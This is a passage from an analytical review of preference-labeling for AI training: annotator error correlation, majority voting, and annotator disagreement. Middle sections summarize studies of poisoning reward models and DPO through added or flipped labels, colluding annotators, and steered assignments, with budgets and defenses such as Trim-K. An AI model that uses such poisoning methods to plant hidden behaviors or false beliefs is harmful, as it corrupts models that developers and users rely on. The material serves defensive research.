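Repeated votes from a single model were almost useless by this measure. Their median hidden correlation was 1.00, and a majority vote of three barely reduced the harm from errors. Banerjee and colleagues' 32 votes from one judge may therefore do little more than balance the order in which the responses appear.

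A developer can use measured correlations to decide how many approvals to require. On held-out items, Li and Hai's method reduced the loss from errors by 16% compared with a simple majority. Less than a fifth of that reduction came from modeling the correlation, and the rest came from choosing a threshold that reflected how serious each kind of mistake was.

### How correlated people's errors are

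Kohli estimates that human annotators are about twice as independent as AI judges. To estimate this, Kohli drew ten of each item's 100 human labels at random and treated them as the votes of ten annotators. These amounted to 4.0 to 5.8 effective votes, which implies an error correlation of 0.08 to 0.16.

This method pools everyone's labels and treats annotators as interchangeable. It can detect that an item is difficult for people in general, but not that two annotators learned the same bad habit from the same trainer. Errors within a real team of annotators from one vendor could therefore be more correlated than errors among ten people drawn at random from a large crowd.

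A more serious problem is that Kohli compared the ten labels with the majority of the same 100 people, so a bias that most people share counts as correct. In the earlier example, annotators are right 80% of the time on most comparisons but only 30% of the time on the misleading fifth. Measured against the true answers, their error correlation is 0.19, and ten votes are worth 3.7 independent ones. If the majority defines the correct answer, the same annotators appear to be right 70% of the time on the misleading comparisons. The measured correlation then drops to 0.01, and the ten votes appear to be worth 9.2.

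The definition also biases the comparison with AI judges. If most people get an item wrong and all the models get it right, Kohli's method records a shared error by the models and none by the people.

Real annotators can agree closely with one another and still disagree with experts. Narayanan (2026), in *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge*, compared five crowdworkers' ratings of 1,600 summaries with three experts' ratings. A single crowdworker's ratings correlated at about 0.62 with the average of the other four. Both groups looked reliable by the usual checks, but the crowdworkers' average had almost no correlation with the experts' average, between 0.01 and 0.07 depending on which quality of the summaries they were rating.

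The study shows that a group's consensus can't reveal errors its members share, but it doesn't prove that the crowdworkers were wrong. The experts saw one another's scores before giving their final ratings, which may have brought those ratings closer together. Some of the crowdworkers' agreement was about which source articles deserved high ratings, and that agreement would disappear if they compared two summaries of the same article.

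Studies that use an outside standard avoid this problem. *Beyond accuracy* (Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann, 2020) used data from people who saw distorted pictures of known objects for a fifth of a second and chose among 16 kinds of object. Two people who are each right 95% of the time will both be right or both be wrong on 90.5% of pictures even if their errors are independent. The paper corrected for this chance overlap with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for independent errors and 1 for complete overlap. People erred on the same pictures well beyond chance, although the image-recognition networks in the study overlapped with one another even more.

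*More Accurate, Less Human* (2026) gives an average kappa of 0.49 for 45 pairs of human observers, ranging from 0.15 to 0.81. Kappa equals the error correlation when two observers are equally accurate; when they aren't, a positive kappa is smaller than the error correlation. At an error correlation of 0.49, ten observers have only about 1.9 effective votes, as few as Kohli's AI panel.

People's errors were more varied than AI models' on a task involving social biases. In *Wisdom from Diversity*, Abels and Lenaerts (2025) asked people and AI models to judge which news headlines were real and which had been altered by swapping groups such as men and women. Individual models were more accurate than individual people, but simply averaging the models' answers could make their biases worse. Groups that combined people and models were more accurate and less biased than groups of either alone.

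The results on headlines support Kohli's view that people's errors are more varied than those of AI models, but people aren't always twice as independent as the models. On the pictures, ten people had only about 1.9 effective votes, while ten identical judges would have one. Judging pictures and headlines is also quite different from choosing the better of two chatbot answers, so a developer can't assume that either result applies to chatbot comparisons.

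### Measuring effective votes in a pipeline

A developer can measure the correlation between annotators' errors directly by using comparisons with known answers. These could include pairs where one response contains a planted factual mistake, or pairs where experts have carefully checked both responses.

1. Have the same group of annotators label all the known comparisons, mixed in with ordinary work.
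2. For each annotator, record a 1 for every wrong label and a 0 for every correct one.
3. Calculate the correlation between these records for every pair of annotators.
4. Average the correlations and put the result into the formula for the effective number of votes.
5. Draw comparisons from the sample at random, with replacement, and repeat the calculation many times to see how much the answer varies.

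The last step must keep all the votes on a comparison together, because those votes are not independent. Hossain and colleagues simulated evaluations of 100 pairs each and found that treating every vote as a separate observation can create false confidence. For one category of prompts, doing so produced a statistically significant result in 28% of evaluations where an analysis by pair did not.

The precision of an estimated error correlation is limited more by the number of errors in the sample than by the number of comparisons. Suppose two annotators are each right on 90 of 100 comparisons. They should share about one mistake if their errors are independent, and about four if the correlation is 0.3. Each shared mistake raises the estimated correlation by 0.11. If they are each right on 98 of the 100, each shared mistake raises it by 0.51. If either annotator makes no mistakes, the correlation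 is undefined.

Klein, Meven and colleagues (2025) found in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* that even with 400 items, the 95% interval for one pair's kappa was about 0.2 wide. The estimate also tends to be too low when samples are small and accuracy is very high. An average over many pairs is steadier. Kohli's estimate for nine judges stabilized after 200 to 300 items, but those judges were wrong about a third of the time. A developer would need roughly 650 to 1,000 comparisons to observe as many errors from annotators who are right 90% of the time.

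The estimate also depends on the mix of comparisons in the developer's sample. In the example with misleading comparisons, nine annotators have 3.6 effective votes when a fifth of the comparisons are misleading. If only 5% of the developer's sample is misleading, the estimate rises to 5.8. A sample is likely to include too few misleading comparisons, because comparisons with clear answers are often the easy ones. A developer who suspects a bias towards length should include enough comparisons in which the longer response is worse, and calculate the correlation separately for those comparisons.

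Random mistakes in the reference answers do less harm than systematic ones, which can hide a bias that the annotators and the reference share. When Hossain and colleagues reversed up to 10% of the reference labels at random, the estimated correlation stayed between 0.208 and 0.226.

The average can also hide a small group of annotators who make the same mistakes. Hossain and colleagues found 319 RewardBench pairs on which the majority of their ten judges was wrong, and removing one cluster of correlated judges corrected 104 of them. The removal could also overturn correct majorities, which that count leaves out, so a developer should check its effect on all the comparisons whose correct answers are known. The developer can also use those comparisons to measure how often one annotator, a majority of three and a majority of nine are right.

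## How few coordinated annotators change a trained model

If InstructGPT's 40 or so contractors shared the work equally, each supplied about 2.5% of the labels. Some published attacks on preference training needed a smaller share than that, so one dishonest annotator might be enough to change the model. But most of these attackers could write responses or pick the most useful comparisons from the whole dataset, which most annotators can't do.

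### Published budgets and effects

In *Best-of-Venom*, an early experiment, Baumgärtner, Gao and colleagues (2024) tried to make a model mention a chosen organization or group, such as Coca-Cola, in a flattering or hostile way. They added 3,500 comparisons to a dataset of 349,000 (1%) and 2,000 to one of 44,000 (4.6%). The reward model then scored responses with the planted message above the ones people had originally preferred 90% of the time on the larger dataset, up from 65%, and 88% of the time on the smaller one, up from 22%. Accuracy on ordinary comparisons stayed at about 72%, so a routine accuracy test would have missed the attack. After one round of training against the reward model, the language model produced the planted message at least twice as often in most experiments.

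*SAFER* (2025) cites two other studies, both from 2024, in which a smaller share of the data was altered. In one, poisoning 0.5% of the comparisons planted a hidden harmful behavior in a model trained with DPO. In the other, flipping 0.3% of the labels, which would be 90 labels in a dataset of 30,000 comparisons, was enough to manipulate the model.

Ordinary users can attack a model too, if its developer trains on their upvotes and downvotes. In *LLM Hypnosis*, Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) found that one user with no special access could plant false facts and insecure coding habits with a few hundred votes. To establish an upper limit, they also put poisoned examples directly into the training data. When 200 of the 2,000 examples were poisoned, the model chose the planted falsehood in 97% of multiple-choice questions, and its score on a general knowledge test barely changed. A real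 service would have many more honest votes. They cite evidence that the number of malicious examples matters more than their share, but a test with 2,000 examples doesn't show whether 200 votes would still work among millions.

### Adding comparisons or flipping labels

Two theoretical results seem to conflict on how large an attack must be. Both concern DPO with a log-linear model, in which a response's score is a weighted sum of fixed features and training changes only the weights. In both, the attacker knows the data and training method and wants to move the model to a particular target.

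In *Policy Teaching via Data Poisoning in Learning from Human Preferences*, Nika, Nöther and colleagues (2025) proved that attackers who add their own comparisons can always add enough to change the trained model, and that the number sufficient is proportional to the size of the honest dataset. In *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF*, Yang, Xu and Lai (2026) found that flipping a small, well-chosen set of existing labels can also be enough.

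Flipping a label can change a model much more than adding a comparison. Suppose the attacker's target model would give the worse of two responses a 90% chance of winning. An honest label pulls the model away from that target with 90% of the maximum force. Adding a copy of the comparison with a false label pushes toward the target with only 10%, because the target model already gives that outcome a 90% chance. Flipping the honest label removes the 90% pull and adds the 10% push, so one flip has the same effect as ten added copies. Attackers who can write their own responses, as Nika and colleagues assume, can do better than copying existing comparisons.

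The results also conflict less than they seem to. Yang and colleagues cite the 2025 theory as showing that an attacker needs to add many comparisons, but the proportional figure is only shown to be enough. The proven minimum falls by one for each honest comparison, so it soon becomes useless. For example, with a regularization strength of 1 and a target 10 units away from the starting model, the attacker needs at least 360 comparisons if there are no honest ones. With 360 honest comparisons, the proven minimum is zero.

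For flips, Yang and colleagues proved a minimum that doesn't vanish in this way:

number of flips ≥ total pull of the honest data away from the target / largest shift one flip can cause

The total pull is a sum over all the comparisons, so for a fixed target it should grow with the dataset. If the average pull per comparison is 2% of the largest shift, the attacker must flip at least 2% of the labels, whether there are 1,000 or a million. Flipping a small share of the labels therefore works only for targets where the average pull from the honest data is weak.

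The researchers tested only targets that they knew a few flips could reach. They picked 7 of 50 real comparisons, or 10 of 401, set the target by the effect of flipping them, and tested whether their methods could find those flips. The methods succeeded, and the retrained model ended up about 19 times as far from the honestly trained model as from the target. This shows that attackers can find a small set of flips that works when one exists, but not that one exists for every target.

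*Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment* (Kusaka, Saito and colleagues, 2025) explains why an attacker who chooses which labels to flip can succeed with few flips. If the features are fixed, the labels affect a linear reward model only through one total per feature. With 30,000 comparisons and 1,000 features, many different sets of flips produce the same totals, and the attacker can use the smallest set. The attacker therefore tends to need fewer flips when the model has few features relative to the number of comparisons.

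A bloc of annotators is in a weaker position than these attackers because it sees only the comparisons its members label and probably doesn't know the developer's features or training settings. A real bloc would probably need more than the theoretical minimums, which describe the best an attacker could do.

### A defense against a limited number of flips

In October 2026 the same three researchers published a defense, *Robust Direct Preference Optimization Under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (Yang, Xu and Lai, 2026). In a log-linear model, the largest effect of a flip depends only on how far apart the two responses' features are, so the developer can calculate it before training, without knowing which labels are false. Their method, Trim-K, assumes that the attacker flipped at most K labels and removes the K comparisons whose flips could do the most damage. A softer version keeps them at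 reduced weight.

The guarantee limits how far the average training gradient can stray from what all the honest data would give:

error ≤ bias from removing data + Kδ / (N − K)

N is the number of comparisons and δ is the largest effect a flip can have among those that remain. The second term is about 1% of δ when 1% of labels are flipped, and 43% of δ when 30% are flipped. The bound holds for every set of up to K flips, including sets chosen by someone who knows the defense. Under further assumptions, it also limits how far the trained model can drift, though this limit may be loose. The proof doesn't cover training a whole neural network, and it fails if the developer sets K too low.

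In the main test, the researchers flipped 30% of the labels on 160,000 comparisons from Reddit, which they call a severe stress test. The table shows how far each trained model's choices among 100 candidate responses differed from those of a model trained with ordinary DPO on honest labels. The measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the choices are identical. The "pull" is an extra penalty for moving away from the starting model.

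| Training method | Random flips | Flips on the most influential comparisons | Flips chosen to reach a target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO | 0.041 | 0.155 | 0.289 |
| DPO corrected for random noise | 0.010 | 0.304 | 1.079 |
| Trim-K | 0.039 | 0.018 | 0.335 |
| Pull only | 0.087 | 0.109 | 0.130 |
| Trim-K with pull | 0.092 | 0.080 | 0.118 |

Under ordinary DPO, the targeted flips did seven times as much damage as the same number of random ones. The correction for random noise worked very well on random flips but made the targeted attack nearly four times as harmful. Trimming alone also made the attack slightly more harmful, because it removed only 42% of the flipped comparisons along with many honest ones. Trimming with the pull did much better, mostly because of the pull.

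These defenses cause divergence even when nobody attacks. If the developer trims 30% of an entirely honest dataset, the divergence is 0.018 for Trim-K and 0.007 for the softer version. The pull alone produces a divergence of 0.069. The combination would produce about 0.080, the same as under the attack on the most influential comparisons, because trimming leaves the same honest data in both cases.

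On three smaller datasets, the targeted attack needed to flip a large share of the labels. Its target was roughly the reverse of what the model learned from the honest labels. Flipping 5% of labels canceled only about a third of the honest data's effect, while flipping 30% canceled 83% to 90%. The attack method doesn't always find the best labels to flip, so a better method might need fewer flips. At 5%, the defenses that included the pull moved the model further from the honest result than the attack did, so a developer who expects only a few flips might do better without those defenses.

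### How many colluders a jury of three can absorb

None of these attack studies trained a model on majority votes that included malicious annotators. Most had one label per comparison. Kusaka and colleagues allow several labels per comparison in their theory, but their model learns from each label separately. The effect of grouping on these budgets therefore has to be calculated.

Suppose 10% of a large pool of annotators collude, everyone does the same amount of work, and each jury is drawn at random. The probability that colluders hold at least two of three seats is

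3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 0.028

The colluders hold a majority in 2.8% of juries, whereas with single labels they would decide 10% of the comparisons. This protection disappears if they can choose which comparisons to label. They supply 3,000 of the 30,000 labels, so they can decide 1,500 of the 10,000 comparisons, or 15%, by placing two labels on each.

| Labels per comparison | Comparisons from 30,000 labels | Colluders hold a majority, random juries | Colluders hold a majority, free choice |
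|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30,000 | 10% | 10% |
| 3 | 10,000 | 2.8% | 15% |
| 5 | 6,000 | 0.9% | 17% |
| 9 | 3,333 | 0.09% | 18% |

For the same total number of votes, grouping makes the attack worse when colluders choose which comparisons they label. There are fewer labels to control, and each takes only a bare majority of its votes. In the running-shoe example, 1% of comparisons mention the brand. With three votes per comparison, there are 100 such comparisons, and colluders can decide all of them with 200 votes. With single labels, there are 300 such comparisons, and colluders need 300 votes. If three annotators are instead assigned to each comparison at random, colluders who make up 10% of annotators would hold a majority on only about three of the 100.

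The same calculation translates the published budgets into numbers of people. To decide a given share of labels in a workforce of 40 with equal workloads, a bloc would need:

| Share of labels to decide | Colluders needed, single labels | Colluders needed, random juries of three |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3% | 1 | 2 |
| 1% | 1 | 3 |
| 5% | 2 | 6 |

Juries of three therefore make an attack only slightly harder. The main protection is that colluders can't choose which juries they control, while the most effective attacks depend on choosing the right comparisons. Random assignment provides some of this protection even with only one label per comparison.

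Colluders also influence juries they don't control, because honest annotators make mistakes. If honest annotators are right 70% of the time and the colluding tenth always chooses the worse response, the accuracy of single labels falls from 70% to 63%. The accuracy of random juries falls from 78% to 69% with three members and from 90% to 79% with nine. Larger juries lose more accuracy but are still right more often.

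### Steering a model with honest votes

Whoever assigns the comparisons can steer the result even when every annotator is honest. *Feedback Gerrymandering* (Liu, Guo and Conitzer, 2026) illustrates this with two honest annotators who each judge one response. Alice is more likely than Bob to call health advice unsafe and less likely to call political answers unsafe. Both responses may pass if Alice judges the political answer and Bob judges the health advice, but both may fail if they swap.

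Counting votes can't detect this manipulation because it leaves every count unchanged. In the study, each person kept the same workload, each response kept the same number of judges, and any demographic quotas stayed the same. Hidden comparisons with known answers wouldn't reveal it either, since nobody gives a false label. An auditor would have to check whether people's past judgments predict which items they received.

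Liu and colleagues prove that choosing who votes on which comparison can also reverse majority votes. In the smallest case of their theorem, 27 people compare three responses in pairs. If everyone votes on every pair, each pair comes out 15–12 in favor of the same ranking. But if each person votes on only one pair, with nine voters per pair, the organizer can make any chosen pair come out 7–2 for that ranking or 6–3 against it. The theorem uses a group constructed to make these results possible. With real judgments about chatbot safety, 29 of the 120 changes the researchers attempted were impossible under the original quotas, even for an organizer who knew everyone's answers.

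In the experiments, the organizer had less information. It knew how people had judged earlier items but not how they would judge new ones. Three people judged each item, and a model learned from the average of their judgments. By far the largest effect came in a test where 104 people judged chatbot responses. Models trained under the steered assignment flagged 72% of new responses as unsafe, compared with an average of 16% for models trained under two neutral assignments. In three other designs, steering raised the share flagged by five to nine percentage points compared with a wider set of neutral assignments, and in one of these designs the uncertainty range included zero.

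In another test, 48 people rated hazards in road videos. Assigning people to videos to push ratings up or down moved the trained model's average rating by about 3.5 points out of 100 in either direction. Increasing the panel size from three to six only reduced the gap between the two steered models from 7.0 points to 6.3. This is the closest these studies come to testing whether larger groups protect a trained model, although people gave ratings instead of comparing responses. The gap disappeared when the researchers shuffled each person's past judgments among the earlier videos, so the organizer's influence depended on knowing which kinds of content each person judged harshly.

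Annotators who choose their own tasks can have a similar effect. *Leaderboard Hacking* (2026) studies the effect on public rankings of AI models, not on models trained from the votes. Voters write the prompts, so a voter who wants to promote a model can write only in the language the model handles best and then judge honestly. The researchers simulated this with up to 10,000 extra votes, about 10% of the dataset.

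### Random assignment, identity checks and limits

Random assignment protects against both dishonest blocs and a biased organizer, provided neither can change the assignments afterwards. Liu and colleagues found that even partial randomness helps. In the road test, they fixed half the assignments by a rule that ignored past judgments and let the organizer choose the rest. This reduced the gap between the two steered models from 7.0 to 2.8 points with the same number of judgments. Giving each person a fixed mix of content was less reliable, since it narrowed the gap on the road videos but not on the chatbot responses.

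Letting annotators skip comparisons can undo random assignment. Suppose a tenth of annotators collude and skip every comparison that doesn't mention the brand, so each of them goes through nine times as many offers as any other annotator. The colluders then fill half the places on the comparisons that mention the brand and hold a majority in half of those juries. A developer can limit skips, or record them and look for annotators who skip everything except one topic.

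A limit on labels per person keeps a few fast workers from supplying a large share of the votes. If a dataset has 30,000 labels and nobody may give more than 300, controlling 10% of them takes at least ten accounts. But one person can open ten accounts, so the limit depends on identity checks. Without them, one person could also hold two seats on the same jury. None of these studies tests how well identity checks work, so the argument for them here is based on arithmetic.

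User feedback needs an extra step because, in Hillel and colleagues' attack, the user who writes the prompt is also the only person who votes on the response. A limit on votes would slow the attack, but nobody else votes on the response, so the attacker can't be outvoted. The developer could send such responses to randomly chosen annotators before training on them. This would probably stop an obvious falsehood, but it might not stop insecure code if most annotators can't recognize it.

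## How much disagreement between annotators is error

A majority vote can correct a mistake only if the comparison has a correct answer. Suppose seven of nine annotators choose the longer response, and two choose the shorter one because they like brief answers. The two made no mistake, so the vote only overrides their preference. The jury theorem assumes that every comparison has a correct answer, so its relevance to chatbot data depends on how often people disagree without anyone being wrong.

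### What annotators disagree about

For *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) obtained each annotator's labels for two datasets that had previously been available only with the labels combined. In MultiPref, four annotators compared each pair of responses. In HelpSteer2, three to five annotators scored each response from 1 to 5, and the researchers treated a one-point difference as a slight preference. They called a pair diverging if annotators preferred different responses and at least one preference was more than slight.

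By this definition, annotators diverged on 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs. On 11% of all MultiPref pairs and 15% of all HelpSteer2 pairs, some annotators found one response significantly better and others found the other significantly better. Cohen's kappa, weighted to penalize large disagreements more than small ones, was 0.27 for MultiPref and 0.39 for HelpSteer2, both closer to chance agreement (0) than perfect agreement (1).

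These statistics don't show why people disagreed. If every pair had a correct answer and four annotators each erred independently on 12% of pairs, they would also split on about 40% of them. Zhang and colleagues therefore read samples of the disputed pairs and sorted the causes into ten categories. A pair can have several causes, so the columns add up to more than 100%.

| Class | Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
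|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Prompt open to several readings | 20% | 22% |
| Style | Length | 38% | 44% |
| Style | Format | 20% | 32% |
| Style | Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Style | Technical level | 10% | 10% |
| Refusals | Safety | 16% | 0% |
| Refusals | What the model can do | 4% | 4% |
| Refusals | One response complies, one refuses | 5% | 4% |
| Refusals | Two ways of refusing | 20% | 0% |
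| Errors | False, broken or mistaken output | 14% | 24% |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreements reflect individual preferences rather than annotators' mistakes, and that factors such as length, technical level and unclear prompts influence more than 75% of them. For example, one ambiguous prompt told the model to pretend to be a PostgreSQL database server. One response introduced itself as a server, and the other displayed a command prompt and waited for input, both of which are reasonable readings of the request.

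The table supports that conclusion, with some reservations. The researchers inferred the causes of disagreement from the text rather than asking the annotators. When three of the researchers classified 50 new pairs from each dataset, their agreement was only moderate, with a kappa of just under 0.6. Errors also contributed to nearly a quarter of the disagreements in HelpSteer2, and a majority vote might well help with those.

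Length is the most common cause of disagreement and the standard example of a shared bias. Whether an annotator who prefers long answers is biased depends on what the developer wants the labels to measure. The preference distorts labels meant to identify the more accurate response, but if the aim is to learn what users like, it is part of what the labels should record.

Some disagreement arises only because the annotator has to pick a winner. In *Hidden Consensus* (Chua, Lee and colleagues, 2026), 20 Malaysians judged three responses to each of 107 prompts as acceptable or not, with three people per prompt. On 79% of the prompts, at least two people accepted more than one of the responses. For example, both 1957 (the independence of Malaya) and 1963 (the formation of Malaysia) can be acceptable answers to a question about the year of Malaysia's independence. An annotator forced to choose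 between two acceptable answers may choose almost arbitrarily.

Participants accepted 65% of all responses. If they had done so at random, about 80% of prompts would still have had more than one response with majority support. The observed 79% therefore doesn't show that participants had different cultural and historical perspectives, although Chua and colleagues interpret it that way. The evidence for distinct perspectives has to come from the participants' written reasons.

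The amount of legitimate disagreement probably varies with the task. In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, labels that people and AI models curated together matched trusted human labels on 87% of objective comparisons and 77% of subjective ones. The paper describes some preferences as "inherently ill-defined or non-universal".

### What reward models learn from divided votes

Zhang and colleagues also trained Bradley–Terry reward models on the majority labels and on every individual label. In the table, confidence is the average probability that a model assigned to the response it scored higher, so it should be close to 50% when most annotators called the pair a tie.

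| | MultiPref, majority labels | MultiPref, every label | HelpSteer2, majority labels | HelpSteer2, every label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence when annotators agreed | 79% | 67% | 75% | 72% |
| Confidence when most called a tie | 66% | 58% | 67% | 63% |
| Accuracy on individual labels | 66.3% | 64.8% | 68.3% | 67.8% |

Majority labels made the models more decisive, even on ties, as theory predicts. Accuracy was slightly higher with majority labels, but each test used only 500 pairs, so the differences could be due to chance. Another type of reward model, which predicts the 1-to-5 scores directly, was slightly more accurate when trained on every label (67.5%) than on majority labels (66.9%). Neither result shows whether the extra votes were worth buying, because both versions used comparisons that already had several votes.

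Keeping every label did not teach the models which pairs people disagree on. If a model had learned this, its two scores should usually be closer together on a disputed pair than on an agreed one. Zhang and colleagues found that this was true only 44% to 49% of the time for both kinds of label, slightly below the 50% expected by chance.

An AI judge can also hide disagreement. On MultiPref, the judge named a winner in 74% of the pairs that annotators disagreed on and 73% of the pairs they agreed on. A developer who replaces human annotators with this judge therefore can't tell which pairs people would disagree on from whether the judge names a winner.

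### Estimates that count disagreement as noise

Other researchers have described similar data as full of errors. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* used Cleanlab, a tool that looks for labels at odds with a model's predictions. Cleanlab flagged 39% of the labels in HH-RLHF as potentially noisy, 48% in SHP, a dataset based on Reddit votes, and between 1.4% and 6.1% in three datasets with ratings or severity grades.

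Much of this contrast may arise because the study labeled each response separately, not as part of a pair. HH-RLHF records only which of two responses won, so a response's label presumably depends on its opponent. If a mediocre answer beats a rude one and a nearly identical answer loses to an excellent one, the two similar answers get opposite labels even though neither annotator made a mistake.

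This effect can be large. Suppose annotators always choose the better response and each pair is drawn at random from the same pool. A response from the better half of the pool still loses 25% of the time, because it is sometimes paired with an even better one. A tool that flags labels where a good response loses would flag a quarter of these correct labels. The 39% is therefore a poor estimate of how often annotators erred.

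The paper's filter is based on the assumption that similar texts deserve similar scores. It can catch isolated mistakes, but it can't distinguish a mistake from an unusual preference, and it will miss errors that annotators make consistently. The paper acknowledges that the method may fail if the noise resembles the regular patterns of clean data. A group of annotators who always favor the same brand would produce that kind of noise.

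Estimates also depend on what the labels are compared with. Cleanlab flagged 3.6% of the labels in HelpSteer and 6.1% in UltraFeedback, but *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025) found that the scores in both datasets often conflicted with a specialized reward model. That model learned from other people's preferences, so a conflict could mean that the label is wrong, that the model is wrong, or that the two groups of people wanted different things.

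*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) accepts that annotators can legitimately differ over how good a response is, but defines disagreement over which response is better as error. Under this definition, much of the disagreement that Zhang and colleagues attribute to taste would seem to count as error, because their annotators chose opposite responses.

### Asking the same person twice

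If an annotator gives very different answers to the same question, at least one answer doesn't reflect a stable preference. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, looked for such contradictions in two datasets with ratings from 0 to 100. People rated chatbot responses in PRISM and the harmfulness of prompts in PluriHarms.

When the same person rated two very similar items, the ratings differed by at least 15 points in 20% of cases in PRISM and 36% in PluriHarms. One annotator rated the same friendly reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. Another gave the maximum harm rating to one request to override a nuclear reactor's safety systems and a zero to an equivalent request.

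However, the PluriHarms figure overstates the inconsistency, because more than half of the cases came from pairs in which one prompt was more harmful than the other, so the ratings should have differed. On the equivalent prompts, 29% of ratings differed by more than 15 points and 17% by more than 30.

Ghafouri and colleagues then classified 44 cases in which someone had given inconsistent ratings to an identical exchange in PRISM:

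- In 57%, the annotator seemed to have no real opinion, as with the greeting.
- In 32%, the annotator seemed to form an opinion on the spot. One person rated a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model at 87 and then at 54, perhaps because it seemed balanced the first time and evasive the second.
- In 9%, the annotator seemed to have misunderstood the task or not read carefully.
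- One case looked like a real preference that hadn't settled.

These are ratings, and comparisons may be more stable. Someone who scores more strictly on Tuesday than on Monday may still prefer the same response. Consistency also doesn't prove that a label is right. A paid annotator who always favors the same brand will pass a consistency test. So will two annotators if one always reads "helpful" as informative and the other always reads it as emotionally supportive, although they are answering different questions.

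Removing inconsistent annotators can therefore change the result without clearly improving it. In PluriHarms, it reversed the majority's verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts. The more consistent half of the annotators gave harm ratings about 13 points higher on average. They may have been more careful, but someone who rates nearly everything at 95 will also be consistent. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether such filtering produces better reward models.

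A developer can learn more by measuring agreement both within and between annotators. Suppose each annotator has a stable preference on every comparison and slips at random. If annotators repeat 90% of their own earlier labels, they slip about 5% of the time. Two people with the same preference would then agree 90% of the time, and two with opposite preferences 10% of the time. If agreement between annotators is 73%, as it was among InstructGPT's contractors, the share d of comparisons on which two people have opposite preferences satisfies

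0.73 = 0.9(1 − d) + 0.1d

which gives d = 21%. If annotators repeated only 73% of their own labels, d would be zero, and random slips could explain all the disagreement. The test can't show whether a stable difference is a taste or a stable mistake, and it overestimates stability if people remember their earlier answers.

### What a vote means in each role

Which labels are wrong depends partly on the annotators' role, among those Coyne distinguishes, and a majority vote means something different in each role. Even perfect data on who disagrees and how consistently therefore wouldn't be enough to identify the wrong labels.

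| Role of annotators | What makes a label correct | What a majority vote does | What a dissenting label may be |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extend the designers' judgment | The designers would agree | Averages out misjudgments of what they want | A mistake, or a sign of unclear instructions |
| Evidence about a fact | The fact itself | Combines independent evidence | A mistake, or knowledge the others lack |
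| Evidence about a community's views | It helps show how opinion divides | Finds the larger side and hides its size | Part of the answer |
| Authority to decide | Nothing independent of the decision | Settles the dispute | A vote for the losing side |

Condorcet's argument applies best when annotators are giving evidence about a fact, because a majority can then be right even when the designers are wrong. The mathematics also works when annotators imitate the designers, since the designers' choice can count as the correct answer. But in that case the vote is only a convenience, and the designers can overrule it by judging the comparison themselves. InstructGPT's developers wanted labelers to imitate them in this way, and when hiring they tested how often applicants agreed with their own judgments.

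When the goal is to measure a community's views, a larger jury's majority vote is better at identifying the more popular response but worse at showing how popular it is. If 60% of people prefer A, the majority of a nine-person jury chooses A 73% of the time, and the majority of a very large jury almost always does. Coyne recommends using the share of votes in this case.

If annotators have authority, a majority vote needs a moral justification, such as fairness. Coyne notes that majority rule is easier to defend when people vote on many issues, because those who lose one vote can win others. But a minority with the same taste on every comparison would keep losing. Coyne also argues that annotators have authority only if they are a random or representative sample of the public and the developer agrees to accept their decisions. Few annotation projects meet these conditions.

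Many projects never tell annotators what role they have. InstructGPT's instructions asked for answers that were helpful, truthful and harmless. In judging those qualities, one annotator might apply the company's standards, another a personal view and a third the likely view of most people. Coyne suggests that this confusion may partly explain why agreement is often low. Developers can address it by splitting the task and using a suitable method for each part. They could take a majority vote on whether a response is true, but record the share of annotators giving each answer on whether its tone is pleasant.

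### A cartel and a minority can cast the same votes

Suppose 30% of annotators always choose the response that recommends a particular brand of running shoe. They may work for the manufacturer, or they may love the shoes. If their labels are the same in both cases, a rule that uses only the labels can't distinguish between them. Robust rules that remove annotators far from the median, or give them less weight, therefore protect against colluding annotators but also exclude or discount a minority with consistent preferences.

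Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues (2026), in *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip*, go further and reverse some annotators' labels. They released the method, TriTrust, in January 2026. It learns one reward for everyone and a trust value α for each annotator:

P(annotator prefers A to B) = σ(α × (r(A) − r(B)))

A positive α means the annotator tends to agree with the learned reward. An α near zero means the labels look random, so they have little influence. A negative α means the annotator usually chooses the response with the lower reward, and training treats each of their labels as evidence for the other response. Annotators don't have to label the same comparisons.

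TriTrust worked well in simulations with a known goal. When one of four annotators always favored the worse behavior, a simulated robot arm trained with TriTrust completed a sweeping task about 85% of the time, while one trained on unweighted labels almost never did.

The labels alone can't show which group of annotators is right, because reversing every reward and every trust value leaves all the probabilities unchanged. TriTrust starts with equal trust values for all annotators, so the larger group determines whether it learns the reward or its reverse. In simulations with ten annotators, it learned the correct reward about 99% of the time when reliable annotators outnumbered adversarial ones, and it usually learned the reverse when they didn't.

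Like the spectral method, TriTrust can count an honest minority's votes in reverse. Suppose the responses differ mainly in length, and three of four annotators like short answers while the fourth likes long ones. Each of the fourth person's votes for a long answer then makes the model's answers shorter, whereas a majority vote would merely ignore this person. Hosseini and colleagues warn that inversion could "override valid preferences" and is appropriate only if all annotators share the same underlying goal.

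TriTrust has only one trust value per annotator, so colluding annotators who label carefully except when the brand appears might go undetected. The method most heavily penalizes annotators who disagree with others openly and often.

A developer needs information beyond the labels to separate the two cases. In *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values*, Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo (2026) studied HateXplain, a dataset that includes some. Three crowdworkers labeled each of its about 20,000 social media posts as hate speech, offensive or normal, and highlighted the words that justified their choice. They disagreed on 49% of the training posts. On 43% of the disputed posts in the test set, they disagreed only over whether the post was hateful or merely offensive.

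Careless reading doesn't seem to have caused these disputes, since it would often have led annotators who disagreed to highlight different words. On average, the highlights of people who disagreed overlapped about as much as those of people who agreed. In 58% of the pairs who chose different labels, the words that both people highlighted made up more than half of all the words that either highlighted. Some pairs highlighted exactly the same words.

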